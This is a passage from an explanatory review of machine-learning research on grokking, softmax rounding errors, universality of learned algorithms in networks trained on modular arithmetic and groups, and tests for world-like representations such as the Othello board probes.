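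Slingshots can't explain grokking in general. Thilak and colleagues saw none with stochastic gradient descent, and Kumar and colleagues' networks grok with plain gradient descent. Slingshots could still explain grokking in runs that use Adam without weight decay, but it was unclear what caused the slingshots.

### Rounding errors in the softmax

The answer turned out to involve the arithmetic of the loss. The softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities, gives the right answer the probability

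1 / (1 + e^(−m)),

where m measures how far its logit exceeds those of all the wrong answers combined. Computers usually store the numbers in this calculation with about seven significant digits. Once m passes 16.6, adding e^(−m) to 1 gives exactly 1. The loss becomes exactly zero, and so does the gradient for the right answer's logit. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, give an example with three possible answers whose logits are 9, −9 and −9. The true loss is about 0.00000003, but standard software returns zero.

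Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call this softmax collapse and argue that it often prevents grokking. They explain that logits grow so large because a network that already fits its data can keep lowering its loss just by scaling up its weights, which also scales up its logits. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and this scaling direction reached 0.9, where 1 would mean the same direction. On this account, most of each update makes the network more confident in answers it already gives. This delays generalisation, and eventually rounding stops learning altogether.

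To test the second part, the researchers trained a network with two hidden layers on 40% of the addition table modulo 113, without weight decay. With the ordinary softmax, test accuracy stayed at chance. When they replaced the exponential function in the softmax with one that grows only linearly, the network grokked. Its parameter norm rose substantially while it grokked, which is another counterexample to the view that the norm has to fall.

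To test the first part, they removed the scaling. Their optimiser, ⊥Grad, subtracts from the gradient g the component that points along the current weights θ, leaving

g − (θ·g / θ·θ) θ.

A transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 then reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without weight decay and without a period of overfitting.

Prieto and colleagues also removed the delay by making the data harder to memorise. They represented each number as a random string of 14 bits instead of a separate symbol. Training and test accuracy on modular addition then rose together. The arithmetic was the same, so it isn't the only cause of the delay.

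Their account also helps explain why the networks of Kumar and colleagues didn't need weight decay. Those networks minimised squared error. Larger logits can overshoot their targets under this loss, so scaling them up often doesn't lower it. However, Prieto and colleagues report that networks with more than one hidden layer fail to generalise in the same settings, which this argument doesn't explain.

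Barron and colleagues separated the effect of rounding from that of scaling by rewriting the softmax to compute the same function without the rounding error. With weight decay, their networks still grokked, but sooner. Without weight decay, a network learning a² + b² modulo 97 with the standard softmax reached 61% test accuracy and then fell to 23% around step 1,250, while one with the rewritten softmax went on to reach 85%. Rounding errors can therefore slow, stop or reverse generalisation, but they don't explain why it is delayed at all.

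Rounding errors in the loss do explain slingshots. When Liu, Cao and colleagues computed only the loss with about 16 significant digits and left the rest of the network at seven, the slingshots disappeared. Thilak and colleagues had suspected that the curvature of the loss surface caused them, but that curvature shouldn't depend on how precisely a computer calculates the loss.

The loss spikes come from the way Adam scales its updates. While the gradients are close to zero, Adam's running record of their size shrinks. If an example's margin then slips back below the threshold, its gradient returns, and Adam divides it by a very small number. Liu, Cao and colleagues measured updates more than 40 times larger than before, which returned the loss to the level of random guessing. The constant ε limits how far Adam can enlarge an update, so raising it prevents the spikes.

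A rounding error can nevertheless help a network generalise. In the modular division experiment of Liu, Cao and colleagues, test accuracy jumped with every spike and eventually reached 100%. Barron and colleagues found that the effect depends on what else controls the size of the weights. In networks with LayerNorm before the output and no weight decay, each spike enlarges the weights, so later updates are smaller relative to them, much like lowering the learning rate. With weight decay, the spikes only slowed grokking. In networks with neither that LayerNorm nor weight decay, a single spike could destroy most of what the network had learned.

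### A delay without new features

Levi and colleagues' linear networks, which have no features to learn, appeared to grok because of how the researchers defined accuracy. In *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026) found a delay that doesn't depend on such a definition. They trained a linear model to separate two classes with a straight boundary, w · x + b = 0. They used plain gradient descent without weight decay, and their theory allows any starting weights.

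The bias b, which shifts the boundary sideways, behaves differently from the direction of w, which sets the boundary's tilt. All the examples influence b early in training, but later almost all the influence comes from the support vectors, the few examples closest to the boundary. If one class has many more support vectors than the other, they pull b away from the value that generalises best, even though training accuracy is already perfect.

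The boundary should pass through the origin, but it lies a distance |b|/‖w‖ away. In the long run b settles at a constant, while ‖w‖ grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps t. Halving the distance therefore requires doubling ln t, which means squaring t. After a million steps, the boundary would still be about half as far from the origin as it was after 1,000.

This model generalises late even though its inputs are fixed and it has no internal representation that could change. A delay between the rise in training accuracy and the rise in test accuracy is therefore not evidence that a network's representations have changed.

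### Predicting the length of the delay

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured how the time to grok depends on the training settings. The study covers 384 combinations of settings for networks with two hidden layers, learning addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97. Of these runs, 28 diverged, 297 grokked, and 59 hadn't grokked by step 150,000. For those that grokked, the step G at which test accuracy first passed 95% roughly followed

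G ∝ D^(−2.04) λ^(−0.64) η^(−0.50) H^(−0.27),

where D is the share of the table used for training, λ the weight decay, η the learning rate and H the width of the network.

| Quantity | Values tested | Effect of doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of data, D | 0.30 to 0.97 | groks 4.1 times sooner |
| Weight decay, λ | 0.1 to 3 | groks 1.6 times sooner |
| Learning rate, η | 0.001 to 0.03 | groks 1.4 times sooner |
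| Width, H | 128 to 512 | groks 1.2 times sooner |

Suppose a network trained on 30% of the table fits its data at step 200 and groks at step 10,000. With 60% of the table, the formula gives a grokking step of 10,000 / 2^2.04, or about 2,430. If the network still fits its data at step 200, the delay falls by a factor of about 4.4, from 9,800 steps to about 2,230.

The formula explains 73% of the variance in the logarithm of G, or 82% when it also lets each setting's effect depend on the others. Kataria tested this second version by leaving out all the runs at one value of a setting and predicting them from the rest. The median error was a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, and one prediction in ten was off by a factor of more than about 2.5 to 3.4. If the formula predicted 2,430 steps, the true value would therefore lie between about 1,600 and 3,600 only half the time.

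The formula can't hold for much smaller datasets. It predicts that cutting the data from 30% to 29% of the table lengthens the wait by 7%. Power and colleagues found that the wait grew by 40 to 50% for each percentage point removed in that range, though they trained a transformer on permutations. A power law has no threshold, so it can't reproduce the steep rise in the wait as a dataset approaches the smallest size at which a network groks.

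Width has a weak effect on the number of steps, but a wider network needs more computation per step. Kataria estimates that total computation grows as H^1.73, so doubling the width more than triples the computation needed to grok. All three widths were large enough for networks to grok, so the formula doesn't give a minimum size. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* treats that as a separate question.

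Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derive the delay from theory instead. If F is the step at which the network fits its data, their law is

G − F ≈ constant × (1/(ηλ)) × ln(‖θ_mem‖² / ‖θ_post‖²),

where θ_mem are the weights at step F and θ_post the weights after grokking. This has the same form as the *Omnigrok* formula and the result of Lyu and colleagues, a logarithm of how far the weights have to shrink, divided by the rate of shrinking. In their experiments, the squared norm fell by a factor of between 7.5 and 28.5. Because of the logarithm, the larger factor lengthens the predicted delay by only about 66%.

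Across 293 runs, the delay was close to inversely proportional to weight decay (R² = 0.97) and to the learning rate (R² = 0.92). Once a network had fitted its data, a predictor based on the law estimated the delay with an average error of 35%. On sparse parity, where the norm rose instead of falling, the law predicts no delay, and none occurred in 15 runs. The proof assumes that the network behaves almost linearly once it fits the data. The formal condition for this requires a width well above 2,000, but the transformers had a width of 128, so the experiments support the law better than the proof does.

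The two studies disagree about weight decay. Under the norm-separation law, doubling it should halve the delay, while Kataria's exponent implies a cut of only 36%. Part of the difference may come from Kataria's method. The fit describes G rather than G − F, and it leaves out runs that hadn't grokked by the last step. Fewer than 60% of the runs with the weakest weight decay grokked, so the fit omits many of the slowest of these runs, which would make the effect of weight decay look smaller than it is. The norm-separation law's exponent of −1 may also fail when weight decay is weak. On MNIST, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark found that networks with very little weight decay generalised sooner than their formula predicts.

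In one of Kataria's own settings, models trained with a weight decay of 0.1 grokked in all five repetitions, at around step 13,000. The evidence therefore doesn't support Kataria's stronger conjecture that weight decay below about 1.0 suppresses generalisation however long training lasts.

### Which explanations are compatible

The accounts based on large weights, lazy training, and early and late biases fit together. Large weights make training lazy, the lazy solution fits the training data, and the network then takes a long time to leave it. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses training as a fast approach to the lazy solution followed by a slow drift towards the rich one. Prieto and colleagues add that the drift slows when updates mostly scale up the logits, and that rounding errors can stop it.

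These accounts conflict over whether the parameter norm has to fall. *Omnigrok* attributes the delay to the time the norm takes to fall, but the norm rose in two of the experiments above. Shrinking the weights is evidently only one way out of the lazy solution. The norm-separation law is consistent with both experiments because it covers only training with regularisation, but this restriction also means it can't be a complete theory of the delay.

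Circuit efficiency may explain why ⊥Grad produces fast generalisation even without a penalty on large weights. ⊥Grad's updates are at right angles to the weights, so they barely change the parameter norm. When the norm is almost fixed, a network that already fits its data can lower the loss further only by getting larger margins from weights of the same size, which is what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency. The same argument applies to the *Omnigrok* transformer with a fixed norm. Both methods may remove the delay because they prevent the network from lowering its loss by scaling up a memorising solution. This explanation is plausible, but neither experiment measured the efficiency of the circuits.

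Prieto and colleagues think weight decay has two main roles, preventing rounding errors and limiting the growth of the logits. If preventing rounding errors were enough, networks with a corrected softmax should do as well without weight decay as with it. In the experiments of Barron and colleagues, the network for a² + b² modulo 97 reached 85% without weight decay and 100% with it. The two runs used different values of ε, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that weight decay does more for generalisation than prevent rounding errors.

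## Whether different networks arrive at the same solution

Networks can leave a memorising solution by several routes, and they may or may not all reach the same internal solution. Universality is the claim that networks trained separately on the same task learn the same solution. If it is true, researchers who work out how one network operates can expect others trained on that task to work the same way.

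The claim comes in three strengths:

- **Same features.** The networks encode their inputs by the same kind of quantity, such as positions on a circle.
- **Same algorithm.** They also combine those features by the same steps.
- **Same weights up to relabelling.** Renumbering one network's neurons produces the other's weights. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections never changes what a network computes, so a difference in numbering doesn't count.

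The third claim already fails for addition modulo 113. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained from different random starts used between three and five frequencies, and no renumbering can turn three frequencies into five. The frequencies themselves also differed, but this matters less. With a prime modulus, multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant turns one frequency into another and leaves the addition table intact, so frequency 14 is no better suited to the task than frequency 35.

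*A Toy Model of Universality* also distinguishes a strong form of the universality claim, in which the same features and circuits arise in every similarly trained network, from a weak form, in which networks share general principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways.

### Permutations: matrices or cosets

Addition modulo 113 is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. The 120 permutations of five objects form another group. *A Toy Model of Universality* proposes one algorithm for all finite groups. It assigns each element a a square matrix M(a), chosen so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements:

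M(a) M(b) = M(ab).

Mathematicians call this assignment a representation, but "matrix code" avoids confusion with the patterns inside a network. The proposed algorithm looks up M(a) and M(b), multiplies them to get M(ab), and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of M(ab) M(c)⁻¹. The score is highest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a circle and the trace is 2 cos(w_k(a + b − c)), so the circular method is a special case of this algorithm.

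In a network with 128 neurons that learned the permutations of five objects, two matrix codes explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. One is the sign, which is +1 for a permutation made of an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. The other uses 4 × 4 matrices. Removing both from the logits raised the loss to 7.60, above the 4.79 from guessing at random among the 120 answers. Experiments on seven mathematical groups and two network designs gave similar evidence. But networks trained on the permutation task from 50 random starts differed in which matrix codes they learned and how many. The paper concludes in favour of weak universality and against the strong form.

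In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) copied this set-up for permutations of five and six objects, but concluded that each neuron helps test whether the answer belongs to a particular coset, such as the set of all permutations that move the object in position 5 to position 1. Apart from the sign of the permutation, they found no evidence that their networks multiply matrices.

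In one example, the permutation applied first moves the object in position 5 to some position k, and contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 to the neuron's input for k = 1 to 5. The second permutation moves the object in some position k′ to position 1, and contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for k′ = 1 to 5. The contributions cancel exactly when k = k′, which is when the combined permutation moves the object from position 5 to position 1. A positive sum therefore rules out the coset of permutations that make this move. ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, so the network needs more neurons with the signs reversed. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of positions, and together they identify the permutation.

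If the account is right, the networks should do better when |x| replaces ReLU, because negative sums would then count too. Across 128 networks, this replacement cut the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Reversing the sign of both contributions left accuracy at 100%, while reversing only one reduced it to zero.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that both accounts are partly right. In the networks they studied, each matrix in a code reorders a small set of vectors. For permutations of five objects, the 4 × 4 matrices reorder five evenly spaced vectors. They prove that a neuron's response to one input has this structure exactly when it belongs to a single matrix code and is constant on cosets. Each of the earlier papers had described one of these two properties.

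This also explains some of the variation between random starts. Two of the matrix codes for five objects use 4 × 4 matrices, but networks learn one of them much more often. The smallest set of vectors has five members for the common code and ten for the rarer one, so a complete circuit needs at least 5² = 25 neurons in the first case and 10² = 100 in the second.

To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned each into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights, without trying every input. They ran the programs on 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects. The program based on their own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks but gave no guarantee for about half. The program based on cosets gave no guarantee for any network. This doesn't refute the coset account, because the program's assumptions may have been too pessimistic.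 A more serious problem is that when Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not be using the coset method, the results were broadly similar.

All of these networks had both the matrix codes and the cosets, but only about half could be shown to combine them as Wu and colleagues describe. Some of the others had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had led them to a worse solution. For permutations, the evidence that networks share features is much stronger than the evidence that they share an algorithm.

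### Clock and pizza

The same split appears in modular addition. The clock procedure multiplies coordinates to add the two angles, whereas the pizza procedure of Zhong and colleagues starts by averaging the two points. The midpoint is

cos(w_k(a − b)/2) × (cos(w_k(a + b)/2), sin(w_k(a + b)/2)).

For 3 + 5 modulo 7 with k = 1, the midpoint lies between the centre of the circle and the number 4, which is halfway between 3 and 5. Its direction gives half the required angle, so the network has to double it. When the first factor is negative, as for 2 + 6, the midpoint lies on the opposite side of the centre, 180 degrees away. Doubling turns this error into a full turn, which does not change the answer. All the midpoints for one answer therefore lie on a single line through the centre, and the regions closest to each line look like pairs of opposite pizza slices.

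ReLU neurons can double an angle without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The resulting logit is

|cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| × cos(w_k(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the clock's logit. The first depends on how far apart the inputs are, so the pizza procedure gives the correct answer a smaller logit for some sums than for others. The four sums below all equal 1 modulo 7.

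| Sum | Right answer's score, clock (k = 1) | Right answer's score, pizza (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 + 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 + 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

With an even modulus, the pizza method can fail completely. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums differ. A pizza network therefore needs several circles, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

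Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers, one with trainable attention and one whose attention always weighted the two inputs equally. In the equal-attention network, making the same small change to the embedding of a or b had almost the same effect on the logits, as expected if the network uses only the average of the two embeddings. The cosine similarity between the two effects was 0.99, compared with 0.33 in the trainable-attention network. When the researchers kept only one circle of the equal-attention network's embeddings, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula explained 75%.

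As the strength of attention was increased continuously, networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. So a network's design and size influence which algorithm it learns, even when the task stays the same.

Some networks may not represent the numbers as circles at all. Among one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy, only 34% met a strict standard for circular embeddings, and the share was between 6% and 12% for transformers with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves. Zhong and colleagues left the study of these networks' algorithms for later work.

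### One algorithm behind the variants

McCracken and colleagues argue that clock and pizza implement the same abstract algorithm in different ways, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. According to the theorem, a number's remainders for divisors with no common factor determine the number modulo their product. For example, a number that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 must be 10 modulo 91. Each remainder restricts the answer to a coset, the set of numbers that share that remainder, and only one number modulo 91 is in both cosets.

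A prime modulus has no smaller factors that would give exact cosets, but a network can instead use groups of numbers that are close together on one of its circles. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the candidates with positive scores are 0, 1 and 2 on the circle for k = 1, and 1, 4 and 5 on the circle for k = 2. The only number in both groups is 1, which is the correct answer.

McCracken and colleagues tested networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. In the first layer, the input to nearly every neuron was close to a wave in a plus a wave in b, and replacing the real values with these idealised waves usually didn't reduce accuracy. With modulus 66, which is composite, networks of every design tended to learn frequencies that produce exact cosets. This is good evidence that the features are widely shared. The claim that the networks share an abstract algorithm is looser, because a description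 broad enough to cover both clock and pizza gives little information about the steps a particular network takes.

The number of frequencies a network uses still depends on its design. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding use every available frequency, which is about half as many as the modulus. Adding a learned embedding or a second hidden layer reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

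Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) challenge the distinction between clock and pizza networks more directly in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They grouped each network's first-layer neurons by frequency and examined the inputs to each group together. If a network averages two points on a circle, these inputs should form a flat, two-dimensional disc. Two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance in pizza networks, as expected, but also in clock networks, including one that Zhong and colleagues had published. Neurons in both kinds of network were also most active when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a mark of pizza networks.

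A fourth design receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. It keeps the two positions separate and needs four dimensions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count it in the same family because adding the two positions turns its four-dimensional shape into the disc.

They conclude that the pure clock doesn't arise naturally. Their theorem alone can't establish this, because it assumes that each neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b, which excludes the clock from the start. Their measurements are more persuasive, but have to be weighed against other results. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that multiply waves, and Zhong and colleagues found a large difference in their sensitivity test, though they also suggested that hybrids exist. Clock and pizza are probably two ends of a range, and networks with trained attention seem to lie closer to the pizza end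 than the name "clock" implies.

### Order that appears after relabelling

*The Discrete-Log Clock* showed in June 2026 that transformers trained on modular multiplication use a sparse set of frequencies, as they do for addition, once the numbers are listed in the right order. Multiplication had seemed to be an exception because Furuta and colleagues, using a different order, reported in 2024 that the transformers used every frequency.

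For a prime modulus, some number g, called a generator, has powers that run through every number except zero. The exponent that produces a number is its discrete logarithm. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents, just as 10² × 10³ = 10⁵. For modulus 7, one generator is 3:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Power of 3, modulo 7** | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
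| **One wave over the exponents** | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so two of them can be multiplied by adding their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which equals 5 modulo 7. Ordinary multiplication gives the same result, since 2 × 6 = 12 = 7 + 5. Because 3⁶ equals 1 modulo 7, the exponents add modulo 6, and the multiplication table for 1 to 6 is the addition table modulo 6 with different labels.

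The last row of the table is a single smooth wave. If the numbers are put in order from 1 to 6, the same values become 1.0, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −1.0. The Fourier transform of this list contains all three available frequencies, although a network that produced it would be using only one.

The same thing happened in a transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113. With the numbers in their usual order, its embeddings contained all frequencies in similar amounts, and none of its 512 neurons had more than 85% of its activity at one frequency. With the numbers in the order of their discrete logarithms, four frequencies stood out in the embeddings and 496 neurons exceeded 85%. The paper reports the same mechanism for ten primes and, for modulus 113, in about 80% of random starts. The evidence for the full algorithm consists of these patterns and doesn't include ablations, so it is weaker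 than the evidence for addition.

Networks that look disordered, or different from one another, may therefore share a structure that the analyst's choice of coordinates hides. But a researcher who tries enough orderings may also find a pattern in noise. Here the ordering comes from the mathematics of the task, and Sivasankar compared it with random orderings, which is a suitable control.

### Grokked and steadily trained networks

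If networks that grok and networks that learn without a delay end up with the same features, the delay can't be the cause of those features. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, tested whether the features are the same by changing only the scale of the initial weights. They counted a run as grokking if the gap between fitting the training data and generalising was longer than the time it took to fit the data, and as steady learning otherwise.

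On addition modulo 113, neurons in both grokked and steadily trained networks specialised in single frequencies. The researchers measured this with a score that is 0.5 when a neuron uses the sine and cosine of one frequency equally, and lower when the neuron uses several frequencies. The average score was 0.43 for grokked networks and 0.53 for steadily trained ones.

In their second task, which came from physics, the network saw a 16 × 16 grid of magnetic spins, each pointing up or down, and had to decide whether the grid was in an ordered or a disordered phase. In both kinds of network, every neuron in the final layer closely followed the energy of the grid, which depends on how many neighbouring spins point in opposite directions. The researchers chose training examples to favour energy over other features, so this agreement is less surprising than the agreement on frequencies.

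The networks differed more in how compactly they stored the features. Manning-Coe and colleagues deleted weights, starting with the smallest, and measured how much accuracy fell. On modular addition, steadily trained networks stayed accurate through more deletion if their initial weights were smaller, but the scale of the initial weights made little difference among grokked networks. With stronger weight decay, a steadily trained network could lose 95% of its weights with a 5% drop in accuracy. By their measure, this was five times the compression they achieved with grokking.

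This extreme case also limits the claim that the features are the same, because the measure of specialisation fell almost tenfold and the single-frequency structure was breaking down. The advantage of steady training disappeared with larger batches and never appeared on the physics task. The results still show that a network can learn the usual features for modular addition without grokking, and that grokking doesn't guarantee the most compact version of them.

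### Why networks might converge

One possible reason different networks learn the same features is that these features produce the largest margin when the weights are rescaled to a norm of 1, which allows a fair comparison between networks. The margin is the smallest gap in the dataset between the right answer's logit and the highest wrong one. As weight decay approaches zero, the weights that minimise cross-entropy plus the weight-decay penalty have a rescaled margin that approaches the largest possible.

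Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, worked out what the solutions with the largest margin look like. They studied a network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input instead of using ReLU, trained on the complete addition table modulo a prime p. If the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, then in every solution with the largest margin:

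- each neuron uses a single frequency, and
- every frequency has at least one neuron.

For p = 113, this means at least 448 neurons and all 56 frequencies.

The proof replaces the highest wrong logit with a weighted average of the wrong logits, and the worst example with the average over all examples. Neither change can make the margin smaller. The new quantity is a sum of separate contributions from the neurons, so the best neurons can be found individually, and each has a single frequency. Morwani and colleagues then combine such neurons so that all examples have equal margins and all wrong answers have equal logits. For this network the average margin equals the worst margin, so no other network can have a larger margin.

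Other weights can produce the correct answer to every sum without relying on just a few clean frequencies, but their margin is smaller. This agrees with the circuit-efficiency theory of Varma and colleagues. For many other groups, the same method leads to the matrix codes.

The theorem explains the kind of features better than their number. It predicts that a network will use every frequency, which is true of simple networks with one hidden layer but not of the transformers that Nanda and colleagues studied. It also uses a slightly different norm from the usual one to measure the size of the weights. Finally, it assumes that the network is trained on the complete table, so it doesn't explain how a network finds the rule from only part of it.

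### Number codes in language models

Some evidence also comes from language models, which are trained on ordinary text rather than these small tasks. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. The models have between six and eight billion parameters and answered between 77% and 98% of the sums correctly.

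In all three models, the representation of a number a was close to a combination of a straight line, along which position grows with a, and circles on which position repeats every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. A line and one circle together make a helix, so the researchers call the whole pattern a generalised helix. The line may be useful because ordinary addition, unlike modular addition, doesn't wrap around to zero. The circle of period 10 encodes the last digit, and the circle of period 2 encodes whether the number is odd or even.

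To check that the models use this pattern, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave a model one sum, replaced its representation of the first number with the fitted helix for a different number, and measured how much the logit of the new correct answer rose. In GPT-J, that logit rose by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's own representation of the new number and 3.09 when they inserted a fitted polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. This is much stronger evidence that models use the pattern than the waves Fu and colleagues found in number embeddings.

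The three models have the same periods, while small networks trained on modular addition learn different frequencies from different random starts. A plausible reason is that people write numbers in base ten, which makes some periods more useful than others, whereas all frequencies are equally useful when the modulus is prime.

It is less certain whether the models also share an algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix for a + b at the position where GPT-J produces its answer. They concluded that a few attention heads bring the two numbers together, middle layers combine them to form the helix, and later layers turn the result into logits. They found a similar helix for the sum in the other two models and concluded that all three use the clock algorithm. But the pizza procedure also produces the coordinates of a + b, multiplied by a factor that depends on a − b, so finding the helix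 for the sum doesn't by itself show how a model computed it.

The helix also does not fully explain how these models represent numbers. For integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, it did worse than a general-purpose summary of the representation with the same number of dimensions.

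## What makes a representation world-like, and how to test it

A representation is world-like if its internal relations match those of the process behind the data and the network uses it to produce its answers. Finding the same features in separately trained networks is not enough, because networks can share features that match nothing outside them. To test whether a representation is world-like, researchers need a world whose true state they know, so most of the evidence comes from board games, simulated planets and maps.

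Let φ(x) be the state of the world behind an input x, such as the position of a city or the arrangement of a game board after a list of moves. Let h(x) be the network's representation of x. There are four tests:

- **Decoding.** A simple function P, called a probe, recovers the state from the representation. P(h(x)) must be close to φ(x) even for inputs that the researcher didn't use to fit P.
- **Intervention.** When a researcher changes h(x) so that the probe reports a different state, the network gives the answers that are right for the new state.
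- **Geometry.** Distances between representations are proportional to distances between states. A weaker version requires only that the same inputs are neighbours.
- **Transfer.** After a little training on a new question about the same world, the network gives answers that depend on the state.

A network has to pass the intervention and geometry tests to meet the definition. Decoding alone is weaker evidence, because a network can contain information that it never uses or that it arranges badly. Transfer is the main practical reason to want a world-like representation, but passing the other three tests doesn't guarantee it.

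A representation can pass the decoding test and fail the geometry test. Suppose a network stores the position of every city correctly, except that it multiplies the east-west coordinate by 100. A linear probe can divide by 100 and recover every position, but the stretching changes which cities are close together. If three cities are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 10), the second and third are 1 and 10 units from the first on the map, but 100 and 10 units from it in the representation.

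### Two ways to store 5,075 cities

Suppose two networks are trained on the flat-map distances between every pair of the 5,075 cities in Park's *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), about 12.9 million distances in all. One network stores all the distances in a lookup table. The other stores two coordinates for each city and calculates distances with Pythagoras' theorem. Both give the correct distance for every pair, so we can't distinguish them by testing them on distances between these cities.

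Now add a city, and give both networks its distances from three of the old ones.

| | Lookup table | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| **Numbers stored for the old cities** | 12,875,275 | 10,150 |
| **Numbers needed for the new city** | 5,075 | 2 |
| **Distances from the new city that the network can give** | 3 | 5,075 |

The distance from one old city places the new city on a circle. The distance from a second narrows this to two points, and the distance from a third determines which is correct, as long as the three old cities don't lie on a straight line. The network with coordinates can then calculate the other 5,072 distances, but the lookup table has no entries for them.

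Rotating, shifting or reflecting the whole map leaves all the distances unchanged, so distances alone don't determine which way is north. This is why the definition refers to relations rather than particular numbers, and why the coordinates needn't be latitude and longitude.

The thought experiment shows what coordinates make possible, but a trained network may not behave that way. When the optimiser adjusts the weights to fit the three new distances, the network may store them as three exceptions without ever encoding the city's location.

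### The circle for modular addition

The circles that networks learn for addition modulo 113 pass the decoding test, and the deletions by Nanda, Chan and colleagues are good evidence that the network uses them. Whether they pass the geometry test depends on what counts as the world. On the circle with frequency k, the distance between the points for a and b is

2 |sin(πk(a − b)/113)|.

This depends only on the difference between the two numbers, the relation that matters for modular addition. But if the world is a dial with 113 marks in order, most of the circles distort it. With k = 35, the number 45 is next to 3, while 4 is about 112 degrees away from 3.

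The circles should also help more with some new tasks than with others. To subtract a number, a network only has to turn the angle backwards, but multiplication needs the numbers arranged differently, in order of their discrete logarithms.

Modular addition is a poor case for distinguishing a world-like representation from one that merely suits the task. The training data come from a single table, and the only world behind the table is the rule that generates it. The circle matches that rule, so it is world-like, but only in a limited sense. A stronger test needs data that reveal a world indirectly, or several tasks that depend on the same world.

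### A board inside the network

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move has to enclose at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the enclosed discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The input was only a list of moves, with a separate token for each of the 60 playable squares. Nothing in the data showed which squares were next to each other.

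After training, the network's top-rated move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether the network had memorised games, the researchers removed every game that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, about a quarter of all possible games. A network trained on the rest had an error rate of 0.02%.

They then trained probes to report whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. The best probe with an extra non-linear layer was wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on the corresponding layer of an untrained network. The untrained network is a useful control because a powerful probe might compute the board from traces of the moves, even if the network doesn't represent the board.

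Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was non-linear. But Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe is enough if it classifies discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"). This probe reached 99.6% accuracy, while a linear probe for black and white never exceeded 75%. The structure was already linear in different coordinates, as with multiplication and discrete logarithms.

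For the intervention test, Li and colleagues altered the network's representation until the probe's output changed for one square. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting missing and illegal moves as errors. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on 1,000 positions that can occur in a game, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on 1,000 positions that can't. The result for impossible positions is the most convincing, because the network can't have learned the right moves for them from any game. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg did about as well by adding a single vector to the representation at each layer.

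The result holds for more than one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*.

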